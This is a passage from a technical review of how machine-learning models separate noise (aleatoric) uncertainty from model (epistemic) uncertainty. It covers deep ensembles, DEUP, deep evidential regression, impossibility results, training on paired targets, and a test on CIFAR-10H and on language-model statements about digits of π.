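An epistemic estimate can pass the repeated-target test and still be badly wrong. In Bayesian linear regression with known noise variance, the posterior variance depends on the inputs, the noise variance and the prior, but not on the observed targets. Targets that contradict the model therefore cannot increase its uncertainty.

In the three-input example, with a very wide prior and a constant noise variance of 1.12, the posterior variance of the line at x = 1 is 1.12/12, or 0.093. With a hundred times as many targets at each input, it would fall to 0.0009. The noise estimate would not settle at the right value, but the epistemic estimate would fall as the test requires. Nearly all the plausible lines would then pass very close to 3.667 at x = 1, although the repeats there average 5. This is because more data narrows the spread around the best straight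 line without bringing that line closer to the true mean.

Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a much more flexible model, to points at both ends of an interval. In the middle, where there were no data, its error bars badly missed the true function. After they added five more points, its estimated uncertainty was close to zero everywhere. An automatic system that used this estimate to choose new measurements would have had no reason to explore the middle.

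*Position* argues that neglected bias affects nearly all current methods in this way. Its main demonstration is a synthetic problem with one input between 0 and 1. Near 0, the true mean oscillates rapidly and there is almost no noise. Towards 1, the mean is smooth, but the noise variance rises as x⁴. The researchers trained a deep ensemble of mean-variance networks on this problem. Near 0, the networks missed the oscillations in much the same way, so their predictions differed little and the epistemic estimate was low. Their variance outputs rose to account for the error, which made the aleatoric estimate high where there was the least noise. A neural network can in principle represent this function, so *Position* attributes the failure to limits imposed during training.

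To measure how much of the variance the ensemble captured, the same study trained 10 networks on each of 20 independently generated training sets. This gave separate estimates of the variance between training sets and between training runs. A deep ensemble of 10 networks captured only the variance between training runs. Every other method tested also underestimated the combined variance, including ensembles trained on resampled data, even though resampling should reproduce some of the variation between training sets.

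The evidence about bias is convincing for this problem, and the same pattern appeared on a real dataset. The comparison with 200 networks is harder to interpret, because a correct posterior variance need not equal the variance between training sets. In the Gaussian example with four repeats, the posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and ȳ. Its variance over many datasets is only 0.25, but if the prior is right, its squared bias also averages 0.25, and the two add up to the posterior variance of 0.5. An exact posterior with a correct prior therefore accounts for bias on average. The objection applies when the prior or the model class is wrong or the approximation is poor, and at least one of these is usually true for neural networks.

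*Position* recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the removable uncertainty. This is a sensible precaution against shared bias, but the estimates can also be too high. Ansari and colleagues found high epistemic estimates in regions where the uncertainty came from noise, and fixed-rate dropout can still show uncertainty long after the data have removed it.

### Estimating the total error first

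Lahlou and colleagues avoid relying on agreement among models. Their method, DEUP (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), starts from the squared-error split. They train a second model, the error predictor, on the squared errors that the main model makes on held-out data. Its output e(x) estimates the total error at x. If a(x) is a separate estimate of the noise variance, the epistemic estimate is

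u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

A systematic mistake increases the held-out errors even if every network in an ensemble makes it, so u(x) includes bias as well as variance.

For a noiseless simulation, a(x) is zero. For measurements, it may be known from the instrument's precision. If the same input can be queried several times, the sample variance of the answers gives an estimate of a(x). Lahlou and colleagues train a further model on these sample variances to predict the noise at inputs without repeats. When no noise estimate is available, they set a(x) to zero, which makes e(x) an upper estimate of the epistemic part. This is enough to rank inputs if the noise is about the same everywhere.

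The three-input example shows the calculation, with the straight line treated as fixed in advance so that its errors count as held-out errors.

| x | Average squared error | Sample variance of the repeats | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.464 | 0.027 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 2.278 | 0.667 | 1.611 |
| 2 | 2.444 | 2.667 | −0.222 |

At x = 1, most of the error comes from the line, and a better model could remove it. At x = 2, the average squared error is slightly larger, but the repeats are too noisy to show a misfit. The estimate there is negative only because it is a difference between two noisy numbers. With Gaussian noise, even the estimate of 1.611 has a standard error of about 1.1. In DEUP, the error predictor and the noise model reduce this imprecision by pooling information from many inputs, if errors and noise vary smoothly enough across inputs to be learned.

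Using DEUP while data are still arriving is more complicated, because the main model's error at an input usually falls once that input joins the training set. An error predictor trained on old errors would keep predicting the earlier, larger error. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra information, such as the density of training data near x and the variance of an ensemble or Gaussian process at x. In their experiments, the input alone was not enough for reliable estimates. To avoid permanently setting data aside, they test the current model on each new observation before adding it to the training data.

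DEUP needs held-out errors from inputs similar to those it will be used on. Where it has none, its error predictor is also extrapolating. Its epistemic estimate depends just as much on the noise estimate, and a variance output trained with the Gaussian loss is a poor choice for estimating noise. If the predicted mean stays on the straight line, the learned variance at x = 1 equals the average squared error, so subtracting it from that error would give an epistemic estimate of zero instead of 1.611.

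## Why one target per input cannot separate the two

Without further assumptions, data with one target per input cannot provide the separate noise estimate that DEUP subtracts, even if the data is unlimited and the model's predictions are right on average.

### Calibration and level sets

A model is calibrated if, within each group of inputs that receive the same prediction (a level set), the outcomes follow the predicted distribution. When a calibrated model predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 per cent of those days. Calibration concerns averages over level sets, so it allows large errors at individual inputs as long as they cancel within each level set. A model that gives the yearly frequency of rain as its forecast for every day is calibrated, and its only level set is the whole year.

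*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. The model gives one group of scans a 50 per cent chance. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each, in which case the model's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Or half the scans may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it is not, but the model cannot distinguish them, in which case its uncertainty is entirely epistemic. The model is calibrated in both cases.

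Suppose one doctor labels each scan 1 for a cast or 0 for no cast, and no scan appears twice. Whether the scans are ambiguous or clear, each label is 1 with probability one half, independently of the others. Any particular sequence of N labels therefore has probability (1/2)^N in both cases, so even a million labels would provide no evidence for one case over the other.

A second, independent opinion on each scan changes this:

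| Pair of labels | All scans ambiguous | Half clearly positive, half clearly negative |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 25% | 50% |
| 01 | 25% | 0% |
| 10 | 25% | 0% |
| 11 | 25% | 50% |

A single disagreement shows that the scans are not all clear. If they were all ambiguous, ten pairs in a row would agree only about once in a thousand times.

Pairs also measure mixtures of the two cases. If a scan has probability p of a positive label, its two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice its noise variance. If a quarter of all pairs disagree, the average noise variance is 0.125, which is half of the total variance of 0.25. The other half comes from differences between scans. The noise variance is an average over the level set, so it does not show which scans are ambiguous.

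### The variance of a calibrated model

Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, give the corresponding result for numerical targets. Let m and v be the mean and variance that a calibrated model predicts throughout a level set. Calibration means that m and v are also the actual mean and variance of the targets there. By the squared-error split, with m as the prediction, a target's squared distance from m averages σ²(X) + (μ(X) − m)² at a given input X. Now average over the inputs in the level set. Since m is the average of the true means, the result is

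v = E[σ²(X)] + Var[μ(X)]

The predicted variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the true means within the level set. The second term is grouping error, the epistemic error from giving one prediction to inputs with different true means.

For example, suppose a model ignores the sign of its input, so that x and −x get the same prediction. The true mean is 3 for negative inputs and 5 for positive ones, the noise variances are 1 and 2, and both signs are equally common. A calibrated model predicts a mean of 4 and a variance of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Splitting the data by sign would reveal the mistake. But there are endless ways to split a dataset, and with one target per input, some of them will separate high targets from low ones by chance.

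Two independent targets at each input isolate the grouping error without any search for the right split. At a given input, the product (Y₁ − m)(Y₂ − m) averages (μ(X) − m)², because the noise in one target is unrelated to the noise in the other. Averaging over the level set gives

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Var[μ(X)]

In the example, the covariance is 1, and subtracting it from 2.5 leaves the correct average noise variance of 1.5. The two targets are independent at any one input, but they covary across inputs because both tend to be below m at some inputs and above it at others.

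The second target has to be a new observation. Foglia and colleagues prove that entering each target twice makes the covariance equal the whole of v, because the copy repeats the noise as well as the mean. Real networks are also rarely calibrated. Adjusting their predictions on held-out single targets can correct the total variance v, but it can't show how v divides between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

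### Four outputs for three quantities

A popular method illustrates what happens when a network has to report this division anyway. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed a network that outputs both kinds of uncertainty after training on single targets. They treat the true mean and noise variance at each input as unknown. The noise variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, with parameters α and β. Given σ², the mean is Gaussian around γ with variance σ²/κ. The network outputs γ, κ, α and β, and γ is the prediction. The uncertainties are

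aleatoric = β/(α − 1)

epistemic = β/(κ(α − 1))

The epistemic part is the expected noise variance divided by κ, just as the variance of a sample mean is σ²/n, so κ works like a count of earlier observations.

The training loss averages the likelihood of the observed target over all the means and variances that the four outputs allow, then takes the negative log. The averaged likelihood is a Student's t-distribution with centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and squared width β(1 + κ)/(κα). Meinert and Lavin (2021) point out in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* that the loss therefore depends on the four outputs only through three quantities. If γ and α are fixed, changing κ and β together so that β(1 + κ)/κ stays the same does not change the loss. In the table, α is 3 and β(1 + κ)/κ is always 4.

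| κ | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |

Two targets at the same input would distinguish these settings. The targets share a true mean, so their predicted covariance is the variance of that mean, which is 1 when κ = 1 and 0.5 when κ = 3. Half their squared difference should average 1 when κ = 1 and 1.5 when κ = 3. Pairs from inputs that receive these outputs could therefore be used to check which setting is right.

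Amini and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, proportional to |y − γ|(2κ + α), which discourages high confidence where the prediction is wrong. The penalty breaks the tie between the settings, but not usefully, because lowering κ always reduces it and β can adjust to keep the rest of the loss the same. Meinert and Lavin conclude that minimising the loss pushes κ towards zero, where almost all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic whatever the data. In practice, training stops before κ reaches zero.

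Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, examined where training stops. They trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³ with noise of standard deviation 3. The width of the t-distribution was close to 3, as it should be, but the reported aleatoric standard deviation peaked at only about 0.7. The value of κ depended mostly on how large the errors were early in training, so the epistemic estimate largely reflected how quickly the network learned each region. They consider the method a heuristic in which only the relative sizes of the epistemic estimates are informative.

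Standard benchmarks do not reveal the problem. Amini and colleagues found that their method had the best average log-likelihood, or tied for it, on nine regression datasets. But the log-likelihood depends only on the t-distribution, so every row of the table would get the same score.

Meinert and Lavin suggest fixing the ratio r = 2α/κ in advance, which leaves three outputs for three quantities. With α = 3, r = 6 gives κ = 1 and r = 2 gives κ = 3. The loss then has a definite solution, but, as Meinert and Lavin acknowledge, choosing r also sets the overall balance between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

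### Intervals that must hold for every distribution

A different loss or a cleverer method might seem to offer a way out. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, shows that no method can estimate the probability of a yes-or-no label precisely under these premises:

1. The training examples and the new input are independent draws from the same distribution.
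2. No exact input value has a positive probability, as with a continuous measurement, so inputs never repeat.
3. The method outputs an interval that contains the true label probability at least, say, 90 per cent of the time, averaged over datasets and new inputs, and it does so for every possible distribution.

The interval must therefore also contain the new label itself, 0 or 1, at least 90 per cent of the time. If the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, the interval's average length is at least 0.9, however large the dataset. One could do just as well without any data by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise. If the true probability is 0.05 everywhere, the minimum average length is 0.25.

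The proof constructs a second distribution in which every input has a fixed label, but whose data look like data from the original. Suppose we draw a list of M inputs, label each with one toss of a suitably biased coin, and fix those labels permanently. The label probability at every listed input is then 0 or 1. We next draw n training examples and one new input from the list. If M is much larger than n², these draws will almost certainly contain no repeated inputs. With 1,000 examples and a list of 100 million, the chance of a repeat is at most about 1 per cent. Without repeats, the data look exactly like data from the original distribution, so the method produces the same intervals. Under the new distribution, those intervals must contain the fixed labels at least 90 per cent of the time, so they must also contain the labels under the original distribution about as often.

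Allowing inputs to repeat removes the obstacle. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) extends the analysis to numerical targets in a known range. With n examples and M equally likely inputs, the width of intervals for the true mean can shrink towards zero when n² is much larger than M, but not when it is much smaller, because about n²/(2M) pairs of examples share an input. With 10,000 examples and a million possible inputs, about 50 pairs do, although the dataset contains only about 1 per cent of the possible inputs.

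At each repeated input, their method estimates a model's squared error with the formula given earlier, (ȳ − f)² − s²/n. It then pools these estimates to measure how wrong the model is on average. Because the interval is based on this pooled value, it has the same half-width at every input, except where it is cut off at the ends of the range.

### Losses that score one label at a time

A model can also express epistemic uncertainty through a second-order prediction, which is a probability distribution over the possible label probabilities. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines whether a model can learn such predictions by minimising a sum of losses, each comparing a prediction with one observed label. The paper tests this on a coin, requiring that the predicted uncertainty fall, on average, as tosses accumulate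 and that the prediction eventually settle on the coin's true probability.

One common loss averages an ordinary loss, such as squared error, over the predicted distribution. Spreading out the distribution can only increase this average, so the best prediction puts all its weight on the observed frequency. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the model would predict a heads probability of exactly 0.7, with no uncertainty about that value.

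Other methods add a penalty for departing from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that if the penalty is weak enough, the model is still certain from the start, and if it is strong enough, the model never settles on the truth. They acknowledge that the proofs may not cover some intermediate strengths. In their simulations with a fair coin, uncertainty at intermediate strengths fell as tosses accumulated, but its level was arbitrary because it depended on the penalty strength. On a scale from 0 for certainty to about 10 for a uniform distribution, uncertainty after 1,000 tosses was 4.9 with a penalty strength of 0.1 and 8.2 with a strength of 10.

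To separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, the loss has to score repeated targets at the same input together. A dataset of tosses of one coin already contains repeated targets at one input, but a loss that scores each toss on its own cannot tell the two apart.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, turn to losses in general. Their premises are that the loss L(R, y) compares a reported second-order distribution R with a single label y, and that reporting one's actual belief should minimise the expected loss. A short argument from their definitions shows why honesty cannot be the only best choice for every belief. If the average label probability under someone's belief is p̄, the expected loss from reporting R is

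p̄ L(R, 1) + (1 − p̄) L(R, 0)

The expected loss depends on the belief only through its mean, p̄. So someone certain that the probability is 0.5 expects the same loss from every report as someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If one report is uniquely best for one of them, it is uniquely best for the other too.

Their published theorems also rule out losses for which an honest report only ties for best, provided the loss meets certain conditions. One set of conditions covers the loss in deep evidential regression. But the theorem for classification is too strong as worded. The squared distance between the label and the mean of R satisfies one of its conditions, and an honest report always ties for best under that loss. The argument about p̄ still holds, because a loss that depends only on the mean of R carries no information about epistemic uncertainty.

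Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior. They argue that learning a second-order distribution from data alone would require a sample of true probabilities, and each input has only one. This is correct for a single input, but true probabilities can vary between inputs in a level set, and repeated labels carry information about that variation. The chance of two positive labels at the same input is the average of p², which is 0.25 if every probability is 0.5, and 0.5 if half are 0 and half are 1. A loss that scores two labels together can therefore distinguish these two cases, and methods that train on pairs rely on this.

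### What assumptions can replace

We can still separate the two kinds of uncertainty, despite these results, if we make further assumptions. The simplest case is a known noise level. If a calibrated model predicts a variance of 2.5 and the instrument's noise variance is known to be 1.5, the grouping error must be 1.

Assuming smoothness can also replace repeated targets, as it does in mean-variance networks. If the true mean changes by no more than a known amount per unit of distance, averaging nearby targets gives intervals whose length shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where d is the number of input variables. Halving the length takes 8 times as much data with one variable and 4,096 times as much with ten. Lee and Barber note that intervals cannot adapt in this way when the degree of smoothness is unknown.

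A Gaussian process makes these assumptions explicit. One function sets how strongly the true means at different inputs are correlated, and a separate number sets the noise variance. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) fits two Gaussian processes to the same data, changing only the noise variance. With a variance of 1, the fitted curve misses many of the points and the model treats their scatter as noise. With a variance of 0.01, the curve passes almost exactly through them.

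The three single targets from the earlier experiment, 1.8, 4 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2, show how such a choice affects the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the true mean has a prior mean of 3 and a prior variance of 4, and its values at inputs a distance h apart have correlation exp(−h²/2). The table gives the predictions at x = 1.5 under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Predicted mean | Noise variance | Epistemic variance |
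|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve, noise variance 1 | 3.06 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Smooth curve, noise variance 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Smooth curve plus rapid variation, noise variance 0.01 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 1.63 |

If the curve is known to be smooth, the data provide some evidence about the noise. The three targets are about 1.6 times as probable with a noise variance of 1 as with a variance of 0.01. More targets would provide much stronger evidence, because a smooth curve cannot follow random scatter.

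The model with rapid variation removes that evidence. Its true mean includes an extra component with a variance of 0.99, which changes so quickly that its values at any two of the inputs are practically unrelated. Like noise, this component adds to the variance of each target but not to the covariance between targets at different inputs. The data are therefore exactly as probable under this model as under the smooth curve with a noise variance of 1. The predicted mean and the total variance of 1.64 are also the same, but nearly all of that variance now counts as epistemic. More single targets would not help unless their inputs were close enough together to reveal the rapid variation. Two targets at the same input would typically differ by about 1.4 with a noise variance of 1, and by about 0.14 with a noise variance of 0.01. In the experiment, the first two targets at x = 1 were 4 and 6, a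 difference of 2.

The same choice is harder to see in classifiers because they usually have no separate setting for noise. Kapoor and colleagues describe a dataset where a few points of one class lie among points of another. If some labels are known to be wrong, the boundary between the classes should ignore those points, but if all the labels are correct, it should bend around them. Researchers often use the same Bayesian network and prior in both situations, so the model must do badly in at least one. The prior's influence can be very large. With 100 classes and a prior that treats every combination of class probabilities as equally plausible, observing one label raises the average probability of that class only from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

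Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, describe how to compute the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that a Bayesian model already assumes. They add an imaginary label at an input, update the model, and measure how much the predicted probability of that label rises. They prove that this rise, multiplied by the original probability, equals the posterior variance of the label probability. For a coin of completely unknown bias, an imaginary head raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives 1/2 × 1/6 = 0.083, the epistemic variance found earlier. For a coin known to be fair, the rise is zero. The rise would also be zero if a model wrongly assumed that the two-headed or two-tailed coin was fair, and only real tosses could reveal the mistake.

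## Training on pairs and larger groups of targets

If every training input comes with two independent targets, a network can learn how far its own predictions are from the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues train a network to predict both targets, giving it the first as an input when it predicts the second. They compare this to letting a student look at someone else's answer, which does not help if the student already knows the material. If the network already predicts the right distribution, the first target does not improve its prediction of the second. If the first target does change that prediction, the network has not fully learned the distribution for that input, and the size of the change shows how far off it was.

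Their method is for targets that fall into categories, such as image labels. Foglia and colleagues extended it to numerical targets, and Ahdritz and colleagues extended it to more than two targets per input.

### Two tosses of the same coin

Suppose a group contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one with a heads probability of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. A model that cannot tell them apart gives every coin a 50 per cent chance of heads. This prediction is calibrated. As with the X-ray scans, pairs of tosses distinguish this group from a group of fair coins, although single tosses do not:

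| Two tosses of one coin | Half 0.8, half 0.2 | All fair |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Heads, tails | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Tails, heads | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Tails, tails | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The value 0.34 is the average of 0.8² and 0.2². Seeing heads on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, because a coin that has just landed heads is more likely to be one of the 0.8 coins.

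The epistemic variance is 0.34 − 0.5² = 0.09. This is the average squared distance between the prediction and the true probabilities, since every coin's probability is 0.3 away from 0.5. The aleatoric variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both kinds of coin, so the total variance is 0.25.

For any label y, the epistemic variance is

V(y) = P(y) × [P(y | y) − P(y)]

where P(y) is the predicted probability of y, and P(y | y) is its predicted probability as the second target when the first was also y. For heads, this gives 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09. Once the network is trained, the calculation needs no new targets. One enters y as if somebody had observed it and reads off the new probability.

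### Why calibration on pairs is enough

A model is second-order calibrated if, in every level set, its predicted probabilities equal the average true probabilities, and the variances and covariances it reports equal those of the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of targets, so one can check it with data even though nobody observes the true probabilities.

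Let p_a be the true probability of label a at an input, and let P(a, b) be the predicted probability that the first target is a and the second is b. The two targets are independent at any one input, so this pair has a true probability of p_a p_b there. If the model is calibrated on pairs, its prediction equals the average of that product over the level set:

P(a, b) = E[p_a p_b]

Adding up over all values of b gives P(a) = E[p_a], so the predictions for single targets are calibrated too. Subtracting the product of the single predictions then gives

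P(a, b) − P(a)P(b) = E[p_a p_b] − E[p_a]E[p_b] = Cov(p_a, p_b)

When a and b are the same label, the covariance is the variance of p_a, which is the epistemic variance V(a). Conversely, if a model's means and covariances are correct, adding P(a)P(b) to each covariance gives the correct probability of every pair.

Ordinary methods for training classifiers also work on pairs of labels, with each pair treated as a single outcome. The loss is −log P(y₁, y₂). It scores the two labels together, so it avoids the problem that Bengs and colleagues found with losses that score one label at a time.

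Second-order calibration also gives an interval for the true probability, which lies within √(V/β) of the prediction for at least a share 1 − β of inputs. If V is 0.0009, the 95 per cent interval extends 0.13 on either side. For the mixed coins, even the 90 per cent interval extends 0.95 on either side, which rules out nothing. The intervals are this wide because the formula has to hold for every distribution with the same variance.

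Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, but held-out pairs make it possible to correct their intervals. For yes-or-no labels, let P be the predicted probability of a 1. The product (Y₁ − P)(Y₂ − P) then equals, on average, the squared difference between P and the true probability. Johnson and colleagues divide this product by the reported variance and average the ratio over the held-out pairs, which should give 1 if the network is perfectly calibrated. They multiply all the reported variances by an upper confidence limit for that average. Before dividing, they raise very small variances to a fixed minimum to keep the ratio from becoming extremely large.

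The corrected intervals are valid for any model and any target distribution. This does not contradict Barber's impossibility result, which assumes that inputs never repeat. But the correction stretches all the intervals by the same factor, so if a model's estimated uncertainty is close to zero in a region it fits badly, the intervals become wide everywhere.

### A test with fifty labels per image

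Testing whether the reported variances are right requires knowing the true probabilities fairly well. Johnson and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label.

Every model was trained first on 50,000 images outside CIFAR-10H with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested on the other half. For all the models, each training step used two randomly chosen labels per image. The pair models learned to predict the two labels jointly, while the other models were trained on them as separate examples.

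The pair models output a 10 × 10 table with a probability for each pair of labels. The table is symmetric because the order of the two labels does not matter. However, this design allows impossible predictions, such as negative variances. If a model gave one coin flip a 0.5 probability of heads and two flips a 0.2 probability of both being heads, the epistemic variance would be 0.2 − 0.5² = −0.05. The pair models sometimes produced negative variances, so the researchers added a penalty on negative eigenvalues of the table. A calibrated model's table never has negative eigenvalues.

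The main measure was second-order calibration error. The researchers sorted all combinations of image and possible label by predicted epistemic variance and divided them into 100 equal bins. In each bin, they compared the average predicted variance with the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. They estimated the squared error from the 50 or more labels collected per image, with a correction for sampling noise equivalent to subtracting s²/n. The table shows averages over eight training runs, with variances and errors summed over the ten possible labels.

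| Method | Second-order calibration error | Predicted epistemic variance | Actual squared error | Accuracy | Second-order calibration error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.065 | 93.9% | 0.521 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 94.9% | 0.134 |
| Evidential network | 0.377 | 0.053 | 0.430 | 88.5% | 0.387 |
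| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 93.4% | 0.089 |
| SNGP | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 94.9% | 0.112 |
| Pair model, ordinary network | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 93.6% | 0.022 |
| Pair model, SNGP network | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 94.9% | 0.011 |

The evidential network is a classification method related to deep evidential regression. An Epinet adds a random input to a network and measures how much the predictions change as that input varies. SNGP is a network designed to keep dissimilar inputs far apart in its feature space, and it uses an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer.

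The best pair model predicted almost exactly the right amount of error on average, while the ensemble predicted about a quarter of it. Training on pairs did not improve the label predictions. The ensemble's predictions were about as accurate as the best pair model's and more accurate than the ordinary pair network's.

The harder version added both kinds of uncertainty. The researchers split each label at random into three, which made the labels noisier. They also rearranged the central pixels of every image in the same way. The rearrangement is reversible, so it removes no information, but it makes the images harder to learn from. The ensemble's squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, yet its predicted epistemic variance stayed at 0.014. The best pair model's predicted variance rose to 0.153 and its squared error to 0.150.

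These are strong results, but they do not show how well the pair models identify individual images with large errors. A model that reported the correct average variance for every image would also have a second-order calibration error close to zero. The researchers also did not use pairs to rescale the other methods' variances. Multiplying the ensemble's variance by about four would have corrected its average on the original images, but the harder version would have needed a factor of more than ten.

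The advantage also depends on how much noise there is. In a single run with rearranged pixels and the original labels, most of the uncertainty was epistemic. The network that counted all its uncertainty as epistemic had an error of 0.051 in that run, slightly lower than the ordinary pair network's 0.056.

### Statements about the digits of π

The same approach can flag false statements from a language model. Let y now be a whole statement. Johnson and colleagues define the model's confidence in it as

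C(y) = P(y) / P(y | y)

For a calibrated pair model, C(y) equals E[p_y]²/E[p_y²], which is at most the share of inputs in the level set where y has a true probability above zero. The chance that the real process would never produce the statement y is therefore at most 1 − C(y).

Suppose a model has no information about a digit and considers all ten values equally likely. If "That's six" makes up 5 per cent of the answers whenever the digit is six, then P(y) is 0.005 and P(y | y) is 0.05. The confidence is 0.1, which correctly implies a 90 per cent chance that the statement is false. P(y) alone would not show this, because a true statement can also be improbable when an answer can be phrased in many ways.

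The researchers trained a small language model on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each paired with two randomly chosen true answers. Early digits appeared more often than later ones, so the model learned some digits and not others. The researchers then sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. Among statements with similar confidence, the share of false ones was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theory requires. For a digit the model had not learned, "That's the number six" had a confidence of 0.29 and "That's an even number" had 0.53. For another digit, which the model had learned was eight, "That's eight" had a confidence of 1.0.

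Some confidences were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Values slightly above 1 usually belonged to true statements, but a few values were far higher. The false statement that the name of the digit eight has eight letters had a confidence of about 15,000. The model gave this statement a tiny probability as a first answer and a far smaller one as a second answer. The training data contained only true statements, so the model never learned what should follow a false one.

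The researchers therefore recommend rejecting statements whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction. This rule produced a share of false statements similar to or lower than that of standard filters, such as ranking statements by their probability. The task suits the method because a given statement has the same probability for every digit it is true of. In ordinary text, uncertainty about the usual style of an answer would also lower the confidence, even if the content were correct.

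### Numerical targets

When the target is a real number, no table can list all possible pairs, so Foglia and colleagues run a mean-variance network twice. The first run takes only x and predicts a mean m(x) and a variance for the first target. The second run takes x and the first target, y₁, and predicts a mean m(x, y₁) and a variance for the second target. The training loss is the sum of the two negative log-likelihoods.

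To calculate the covariance between the two targets, and with it the grouping error of a calibrated model, one draws M values yⱼ from the network's prediction for the first target and feeds each back in:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) ≈ (1/M) Σ yⱼ m(x, yⱼ) − m(x)²

In the earlier example of a model that ignores the sign of its input, the predicted mean was 4, the total variance 2.5 and the grouping error 1. The best straight-line prediction of the second target from the first, y₁, is 4 + 0.4(y₁ − 4). The slope of 0.4 is the epistemic share of the variance, and multiplying it by the total variance of 2.5 gives the grouping error of 1.

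The formula can be very noisy when the mean is far from zero. Suppose the first target doesn't change the predicted mean, so m(x, yⱼ) is always 10, and the predicted standard deviation is 1. The covariance should then be zero, but with 100 draws the formula is typically off by about 1, which is as large as the total variance. Averaging (yⱼ − m(x))(m(x, yⱼ) − m(x)) instead estimates the same covariance and gives exactly zero in this case.

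Foglia and colleagues tested the method on the curve x sin(x), with noise concentrated around x = 0. They trained a small network on 1,000 triples, each containing an input between −6 and 6 and two independent targets. The predicted variance peaked around x = 0, where the noise was. The covariance stayed small throughout the training range and became large only outside it. Changing the noise level by a factor of three had little effect on the covariance.

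They then repeated the test with one target per input, copied to make a pair. As their proof about copied targets implies, the covariance now peaked around zero, like the noise variance. In the sign example, copying the target would raise the slope from 0.4 to 1. Copying does no harm when the targets have no noise, as in a deterministic simulation, because a real repeat would give the same number.

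The method also gave plausible results on laboratory data. In a wind tunnel, the researchers measured lift and drag on a wing section at 45 angles and several air speeds. They recorded 10 seconds of data in each condition and took 250 random readings as first targets and another 250 as second targets. They trained on four air speeds and tested on a lower one. In a second experiment, they predicted the loudness of five tones in the noise of drone propellers, using 780 combinations of blade number, rotation speed and microphone angle. They split each recording in two to get a pair of targets, and held out all the data for one type of propeller.

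| Held-out condition | R², training | R², held out | Average covariance, training | Average covariance, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, slower air | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.0009 | 0.0117 |
| Propeller with three blades | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| Propeller with two blades | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.024 | 0.056 |

The covariance was higher in every held-out condition. It rose more for two-blade propellers than for three-blade ones. This makes sense because the data covered two to five blades, so three lies between blade numbers the network had seen. The wind-tunnel increase is less certain than it looks, because the held-out value had a standard deviation of 0.0098 over five runs.

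The covariances are probably too small, however. With two blades held out, the predictions left 23 per cent of the variation unexplained, and judging by the training results, noise accounts for only a few per cent. If the held-out targets vary about as much as the training targets, the squared error due to the model was around 0.2 in the standardised units of the table, several times the covariance of 0.056. The study also averaged the absolute value of the covariance, which hides negative values that would be a sign that the network is not calibrated.

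### What larger groups add

Pairs determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a level set, but not their full distribution. Suppose a second group of coins is 64 per cent fair, 18 per cent two-headed and 18 per cent two-tailed. Its probabilities of heads have the same mean and variance as those of the first group, so pairs of tosses cannot distinguish the two. Triples cannot distinguish these two groups either, because both distributions of probabilities are symmetric around 0.5.

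| | Half 0.8, half 0.2 | Fair, two-headed and two-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 2 heads in 2 tosses | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Chance of 3 heads in 3 tosses | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Chance of 4 heads in 4 tosses | 0.206 | 0.220 |
| Average noise variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
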